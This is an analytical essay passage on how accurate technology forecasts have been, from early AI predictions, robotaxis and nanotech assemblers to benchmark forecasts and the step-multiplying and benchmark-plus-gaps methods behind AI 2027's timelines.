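In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A few years later, Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". All three forecasts were too early by decades. Simon's was also highly conjunctive, since it required machines to be capable of every job.

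Mitchell quotes these predictions to explain why people are overconfident about AI, so they can't show how common overconfidence is. She also quotes a more accurate forecast from 2008, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. As of late 2026, AI systems can do some research but still fail at much ordinary work, so Legg was probably too early, though by far less than Simon. Pessimists have sometimes been right too. In 1984 Drew McDermott warned that funding for AI might collapse in five years, and it did at about that time.

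The Summer Vision Project of 1966 is often cited as the most extreme case of overoptimism. Seymour Papert planned for MIT students to spend the summer building a significant part of a system that could see. Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects and background, then name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Papert chose the task partly because it split into problems that people could work on separately, so he was counting on the pieces to fit together afterwards. The plan was more modest than the legend that MIT expected to solve vision in one summer, because it began with balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. Even so, it took nearly another half-century to build programs that reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs.

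In 1966 the components themselves didn't work reliably. Even finding the edges of an object in a shaded picture was hard, so integrating the components probably wasn't the main obstacle. The programs that eventually succeeded were neural networks that learned most of the task at once from labelled photographs.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are closer to a real test of intuitions about assembly, because many of the components already worked when people made the forecasts. In 2007 six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic, in a contest run by the US military's research agency. By 2015 experimental cars could keep their lane, detect other vehicles and obey traffic lights on public roads while a person sat ready to take over.

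In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted in a headline that people would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that none of these predictions had come true. On a far smaller scale, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had begun offering the public driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The forecasts were therefore right about the year for one metropolitan area, but they overestimated the number of cars by a factor of thousands.

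Six years later the service is much larger but still local. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in early September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company was adding that area within one week in late October.

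A self-driving car can complete many trips successfully and still need much more work. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles. It will finish a 60-mile demonstration 94% of the time, but a fleet that drives a million miles will get into trouble about 1,000 times. Engineers therefore have to reduce the failure rate enormously after the car looks finished. Once they have, expansion can be quick. One would expect this pattern from a conjunctive event, and it fits both the slow years after 2020 and the recent rapid expansion.

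Regulation explains only some of the delay. Companies needed several permits before they could charge for driverless rides in California, but the service also grew slowly for years in Arizona, which put few obstacles in their way. Cost matters as well. Hubbard notes that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger, a problem of running a taxi business that wouldn't have appeared on a test track. It's hard to tell from outside how much of the remaining delay came from making components work together and how much from a component that was never good enough, such as the ability to judge what an unusual road user will do next.

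### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list is a fairer sample of forecasts than famous quotations because anyone can grade all of it.

Richard Albright, a specialist in technology planning, evaluated the technology forecasts from "The Year 2000" after their deadline had passed. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades, and about 45% of them met that standard. The futurist Andy Hines wondered why the score was so low and graded the list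 himself. He judged 49% of the forecasts accurate and another 25% close.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the looser reading that most of the items merely had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put the odds for those between one to five and five to one, so an item on that list could have a chance as high as 83%. The items on the main list must have seemed more likely than that.

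Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about half. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily getting more capable and cheaper, which made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute.

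The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, which required machines, software, trained staff and reorganised offices. The worst-rated were human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Human hibernation still lacks a working component. The United States had tested nuclear excavation and could move earth that way, but the fallout made it unacceptable. The economist John Kay adds a milder example in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, he wrote, "but we don't want them". The lack of demand for such stores is not evidence of how hard they would be to assemble.

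Kay also argues that someone who extrapolated the pace of change from 1966 would have expected too much in transport, materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Albright gave Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts a high score, but every forecast on their list had the same deadline, so one that was much too cautious would get the same mark as one that was right.

Studies of timing find less bias towards optimism. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts overestimated the time until an event as often as they underestimated it. This is the best evidence from outside AI against a general bias. But nobody can measure the timing error for an event that hasn't happened, so the comparison may leave out the most extreme failures, such as hibernation. The study also found that expert forecasts were the most accurate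 about whether an event would happen, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when.

Shorter forecasts tend to be more accurate, and Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* found that accuracy drops beyond ten years. But a low hit rate can just mean that the forecaster was bold. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions for the next twelve months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. That is about the same success rate as Kahn and Wiener's over 33 years, presumably because the report avoids predictions that are too easy.

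### Overruns on large projects

Construction projects show bias in forecasts more clearly than lists of inventions do, because a budget can turn out too high or too low. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects. Fewer than one in ten finished on budget and on time. On average, solar farms cost only about 1% more than budgeted, while nuclear power stations and Olympic Games cost more than twice their budgets.

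Flyvbjerg attributes the good results largely to modularity. A factory makes and tests a solar farm's thousands of identical panels before they reach the site. Crews get faster with repetition, finished rows can produce power before the others are built, and one faulty panel doesn't stop the rest. Builders of a nuclear station can't test the whole plant until it is nearly complete, and they often change the design before the next one, so they lose much of what they learned. The contrast resembles Simon's story of Hora and Tempus, with panels in place of subassemblies.

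But solar farms differ in more than modularity. They also face lighter safety rules and take far less time to build, which leaves fewer years for prices or governments to change. And an overrun doesn't always mean that someone's intuition was wrong. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate the cost on purpose because an honest figure would lose them the contract. The planning fallacy also makes sincere estimates too low, and a finished project's accounts don't show which of the two caused the overrun.

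### The dispute over molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves, by guiding reactive molecules into place. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He argued that a reaction depends on several neighbouring atoms, so an assembler would need a separate manipulator for each, and they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

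Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers. It would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley pointed out that enzymes generally work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He asked what chemistry the machines would use without water. Drexler said they would need neither water nor enzymes, because machinery would control the positions of the molecules directly.

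Drexler and Smalley could both cite the ribosome, which shows that molecular machines can build to a plan but makes only proteins and needs the rest of the cell to support it. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has made a general-purpose assembler, so people who expected one within a few decades were too optimistic. Smalley's claim that such an assembler is impossible remains unproven. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve.

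The case is weaker evidence about integration than it looks. Smalley did raise a problem of integration when he objected that the parts of one small device would get in each other's way. But engineers still lack a tool that reliably builds solid objects out of reactive molecules, so most of the assembly Drexler imagined hasn't begun. Funders have also paid for very little work on his designs, so the goal could have stayed distant even if it were easy to reach.

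### When forecasters expected too little of AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests for each of the next four years. Professional forecasters competed for a prize of $5,000 per question. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had put together. The best system at the time got 6.9% of them right, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. The forecasters also expected 57% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the best system got 68%.

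The record score of 50% on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been judged slightly too optimistic. The result on a single date is weak evidence of how good the forecasters were, but they had also given probabilities for other scores, and they thought 50% was very unlikely. A second group, which Steinhardt had chosen for its good record, gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be higher than 50% by 2026.

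Some forecasters became more accurate after seeing that earlier forecasts had been too low. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), Steinhardt reports that the MATH score for June 2023, 69.6%, was slightly below his median prediction, while the MMLU score was slightly above his median for that test. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate. The professional forecasters from his original contest again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

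A larger tournament shows the same tendency. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, who have strong records of general prediction. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions have since had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI questions, the superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

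These four surprises are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all of them. In the same tournament, forecasts of climate technology were too optimistic. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as much and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

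At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but the progress it predicted over five years amounted to only four more problems than the best earlier model had solved.

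AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to solving almost all of it in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25%). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

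The last score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction. Some of the early failures were therefore due to errors in the test. OpenAI, which paid for the test, had also seen 28 of the 48 earlier problems and their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

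Fast progress isn't a forecasting error by itself, because people may have predicted it. When traders on Manifold bet on the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2025, one set of odds gave a 50% chance of a score between 10 and 20% and a 28% chance of one between 20 and 30%. GPT-5 Pro's 13% was well within the first range. We would need forecasts for 2026 that were recorded beforehand to show that people underestimated the rise to 97.6%.

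### Are forecasters too slow on abilities and too fast on whole systems?

These cases suggest that people may be too pessimistic about abilities that a test can measure separately, such as solving mathematics problems, and too optimistic about outcomes that need many components, people and organisations to work together. Forecasts about the MATH contest, the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro fit the first part of this pattern, and forecasts about driverless cars, nuclear power stations and carbon capture fit the second. But different people made these forecasts, about different fields and over different periods, so something else could explain the contrast.

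A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 is a better test because the same people answered both kinds of question. Here are their median forecasts for the end of the year, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
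| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Using a computer for simple tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

The largest error, underestimating revenue by nearly half, goes against the hypothesis. Revenue is much closer to deployment than a test score is, because it depends on sales, computing capacity and customers who find a use for the product. An outdated starting figure doesn't fully explain the error. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion. The respondents were also unusually hopeful about AI, since half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more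 cheaply than people by 2030.

SWE-bench Verified also seems to count against the hypothesis, as does an image recognition test in Steinhardt's contest, on which progress was somewhat slower than forecasters expected. That test used pictures subtly altered to fool the system. The miss on SWE-bench may have more to do with the test itself. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a model that hadn't seen the answers may have been unable to score 88%.

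The AI Futures Project made both kinds of prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from coding assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the organisation graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted for one year into the scenario would take about 18 months. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. The organisation preferred it to the average over individual predictions, which was 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

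Again the errors follow no clear pattern. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. AI's speed-up of AI research, a better example of an outcome assembled from parts, fell well behind the prediction, mainly because the organisation had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

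Forecasters who grade their own predictions make choices that can change the result. Progress on METR's time horizons was slightly ahead of the predicted pace when compared with the forecasting model's central path, but two-thirds of the predicted pace when compared with the path on the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later regraded the predictions and put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and China had also not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. An outside count, *AI 2027 tracker*, lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The scenario's boldest claims, in which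 AI takes over AI research, are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

Older forecasts also underestimated some outcomes that depended on assembling many parts. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, reviewed fifty years of forecasts for American factories. Technologies meant to integrate a factory's separate machines and departments fell short of expectations in the 1980s, as the hypothesis predicts, but factories adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds that mobile telephones and computers surprised even some of their makers. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technological changes themselves. This suggests that social outcomes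 are harder to predict, but not that people expect them too soon.

The first half of the hypothesis describes forecasts of AI tests from 2021 and 2022 well, and later ones less well. There is also a selection effect, because researchers build new tests from problems that current systems fail, and developers then work to raise the scores. A low score on a famous test is therefore unusually likely to rise. The second half of the hypothesis holds for many large physical systems but fails for several products that spread very quickly.

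When a technology arrives late, integration is also rarely the clear cause. Carbon capture machines work, but they are expensive and few people will pay for what they do. Nobody wanted the automated stores, hibernation lacks a component, and promoters deliberately understate the cost of some projects. The clearest cases are those where people had working parts and a strong reason to combine them, such as OS/360, the synthetic cell and, to some extent, the driverless car.

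The products that beat expectations relied largely on repeating finished work. A company can finish a chatbot once and serve it to millions of people through computers and phones they already own. Users do much of the remaining integration themselves by fitting it into their own work. Mobile networks needed more construction, but much of it meant installing the same equipment repeatedly, as with solar panels. The builders of a nuclear station with a new design, by contrast, have to solve many problems afresh. Forecasters may therefore underestimate how fast a technology will spread when people can copy a finished unit, and overestimate it when each new site needs its own integration.

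This distinction comes from the cases it explains, so it needs a test on other cases, which robotaxis could provide. If Waymo has to solve new problems in every city, its growth should stay slow. If its driving system now works in a new city with little extra effort, people who remember the failed forecasts for 2020 will probably underestimate its growth.

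## How should a forecast allow for the work of assembly?

A forecaster who thinks she knows how hard a system will be to assemble still has to turn that judgement into a date or a probability. People who forecast AI mostly use one of three methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying steps | A chance of success for each necessary step | The chance that the whole exists by a given date | Some steps aren't necessary, or success at one makes the next more likely |
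| Benchmark plus gaps | The date when AI masters a test, and a time for each ability the test leaves out | A range of dates | The list omits a gap that takes years |
| Reference class | How long similar projects took | A typical duration | People disagree about which projects are similar |

### Ten steps to less than 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied their way to one of the lowest estimates in the field. They wrote it for an essay contest whose definition of AGI was demanding. The AI had to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a superhuman but expensive system would not count, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

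| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% |
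| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied their probabilities for ten steps and got 0.4%. A forecaster would need to give each step about 79% to get 10%, and they thought that probabilities high enough to pass 10% would be unreasonable.

A critic can see from the table which number to dispute and how much it affects the overall probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, thought the forecast greatly overestimated the computation needed to run an AGI. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecast's median was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or at least 100 million times as much. Even if he is right and the chance of cheap AGI is 80% instead of 16%, the overall probability rises only to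 2%. If all five technical steps were certain, it would be 38%, because regulation, war and the other disruptions could still prevent success.

The definition matters at least as much as any single estimate. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work, at any price, can leave out the figures for robots, low running costs and a huge expansion of chip production. If she accepts the other seven figures, her answer is about 9%, more than 20 times the original forecast.

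A forecast also has to make clear what each step covers. A commenter on the forum version of the paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asked what its 60% chance of success at the first step, algorithms, meant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had supported that number with evidence of how complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later steps also allowed for algorithms that exist but are too slow to be useful. If the 40% chance of failure at the first step already includes some of those cases, the calculation counts them twice.

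### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case in *The multiple stage fallacy* to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

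The chance that several things all happen always equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Multiplying is therefore valid, but people go wrong when they multiply chances that ignore the earlier successes.

Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a forecaster gives each a 0.8 chance. If the steps are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Now suppose she thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 0.95 chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 0.65 chance. Before the project starts, each step still has a 0.8 chance. But the project succeeds 60% of the time if the problem is easy and 1.3% of the time if it is hard, so its overall chance is 31%, nearly three times as high.

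The difference arises because each success is evidence that the world is easy. After one success, the chance that the world is easy rises from 50% to 59%, and the chance of the next step succeeding rises from 80% to 83%. That chance reaches 91% for the sixth step, after five successes, and 94% for the tenth and last, after nine. Multiplying the chances of all ten steps gives 31%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, so they avoided the simplest form of this mistake. But the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a forecaster can know the rule and still adjust too little, because imagining a success changes her mind less than seeing one. If the forecaster in the example raised her estimate only to 0.85 after the first success and kept it there, she would get 19% instead of 31%.

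People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of success, the whole has an 82% chance, but someone who gives each step only 90% to avoid overconfidence will get 35%. Arbital adds that the fallacy may be more persuasive to readers who know that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening, since a low product looks like the right correction for that bias.

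*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point is relevant to why people fail to multiply the chances of independent events. It may even explain some of what looks like poor reasoning in the experiments on compound events. The steps of a project are seldom independent in the way that marbles drawn from a bag are, so a person used to projects has some reason to distrust the result of multiplying the chances.

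A list of steps can also leave out alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates before the party's convention, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage, a contested "endgame". If a goal has three independent routes and each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 29%.

Shared uncertainty increases the chance that a single route works, but it makes extra routes less useful. Suppose all three routes have ten steps and are in the same world, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each route has a 31% chance of working, so if the routes were independent, at least one would work 67% of the time. Because they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance is only 49%. The forecaster still gives every step a 0.8 chance, but her answer has risen from 11% to 49% because of how she thinks the steps and routes are connected.

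An optimist can misuse a list of routes just as a sceptic can misuse a list of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the optimist's error. Suppose someone names 20 independent ways to reach a goal, each with a true chance of 0.1%. The chance that at least one works is 2%. If she rates each at 5%, which sounds cautious, she will put the overall chance at 64%.

Yudkowsky calls multiplying stages a "doomed methodology" and advises people never to use it. This seems too strong, since a forecaster who refuses to multiply still has to judge how likely the whole is, and the experiments suggest that an unaided guess will give too little weight to the number of parts. A forecaster who does multiply can guard against the fallacy by asking how likely the last step would seem if she had watched all the others succeed. For each step, she can also ask whether anyone could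 reach the goal without it. If so, the step belongs in the calculation only as one of several routes.

### Starting from a test and adding the gaps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of success by a fixed date. The benchmark-plus-gaps method gives a range of dates instead, because the forecaster assumes that progress will eventually close every gap and estimates how long each will take. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, used this method to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding the company's best engineer can do. The company also had to be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast, on 5% of its computers.

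Lifland and Jurkovic started with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks such as speeding up a program or writing code to train a model. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best system, scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the test as mastered at 1.5, roughly what the best human expert could achieve. A curve fitted to earlier scores reached that level in 2026.

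An AI that masters RE-Bench might still be a poor engineer at a real company, because the tasks are short, involve little existing code and come with a program that scores each attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed what was missing and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take. Forecasters at a company called FutureSearch did the same:

| Gap between mastering RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
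|---|---|---|---|
| Completing projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the special skills of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
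| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median total time is usually somewhat longer than the sum of the medians for each gap, because each estimate has a long upper tail. One gap can easily take years longer than expected (Lifland's range for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months), but none can take less than zero time. To allow for this, the model draws a value for each gap thousands of times and adds up each set. It also partly correlates the values, because if an AI takes a long time to close one gap, it will probably take a long time to close others.

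But the model also assumes that AI will speed up its own development, which makes its forecast earlier. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed, with the speed-up growing until then. In April 2025 the method gave a median date of 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

FutureSearch's forecasters write in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they roughly agreed with the other forecasters about when AI would master RE-Bench, but disagreed about the gaps that would remain after that, above all working without feedback. They noted that AI agents had consulted RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Agents got many of their gains by making small changes and keeping those that scored better, which they can't do if nobody has written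 a scoring program. FutureSearch also expected that an AI at a real company would have to cope with dozens of people whose wishes conflict and keep changing.

Jurkovic tried to measure this gap using tasks that METR rates as "messy", meaning closer to real work in ways such as having less clear feedback. On messy tasks that take people less than an hour, the best systems performed about as well as systems from 15 months earlier had on tidier tasks. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. He still settled on three months because he expected an AI that had closed the earlier gaps to have closed much of this one too. Lifland used OpenAI's o3-mini to work out the range from multiplying several rough guesses together, and kept the answer because it seemed about right.

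The gap most like integration is the one for several interacting projects, such as a system that trains models and another that analyses the results. All the forecasters allowed about one or two months for it because they thought an AI that could work for a month in a huge body of code would already have most of the necessary skill. They may be right, but this kind of judgement went wrong at IBM, where Brooks found that making a program work as part of a larger system tripled its cost.

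### The bug and the missing gaps

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Part of it concerned the growth of time horizons. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

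So the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of the starting horizon, which doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon just as soon as one that could handle 15-minute tasks.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters answered that they expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They also defended the idea of an infinite horizon, because the scale measures human working time and an AI that does everything better than people, however long it takes them, has no limit on that scale. This is a reasonable defence of the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't show that the acceleration starts at horizons of minutes. Lifland himself thought it would become substantial at horizons between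 weeks and months.

titotal also noticed that the model, run backwards, implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause turned out to be a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up progress 3.06 times when Lifland had meant 1.87 times. Fixing it moved the median back by about nine months. After this and other corrections, some of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the simpler model based only on time horizons moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Its chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

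titotal concluded that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The forecasters replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. The corrections support both sides. Critics could find a two-year error only because the forecasters had published their assumptions and code. But a reader who had trusted the original date had no way to know that a line of code was responsible for nine months of it. And much of the model was intuition anyway. Although the write-up includes a fitted curve for RE-Bench, the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which in Lifland's case ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

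Checking the code would not reveal a gap that nobody had listed. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires and discover more gaps after AI closes the first ones. The reply there is that earlier tests were more obviously far from the goal, though it concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The allowance for overlooked gaps is meant to cover this problem, but Lifland put it at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7, and neither had much to base the number on.

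### From lists of gaps to measured speed

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced the list of gaps with a model that used the growth of METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

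By August the forecasters considered the required horizon a serious weakness, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

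months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

Uplift is a better measure for a question about assembly because it shows how much AI helps at a working company, where code is messy and instructions are vague. Any difficulty in fitting AI into the work already lowers the number, so nobody has to list the gaps in advance.

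However, the present uplift is hard to measure. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in the spring of 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives one in the autumn of 2027.

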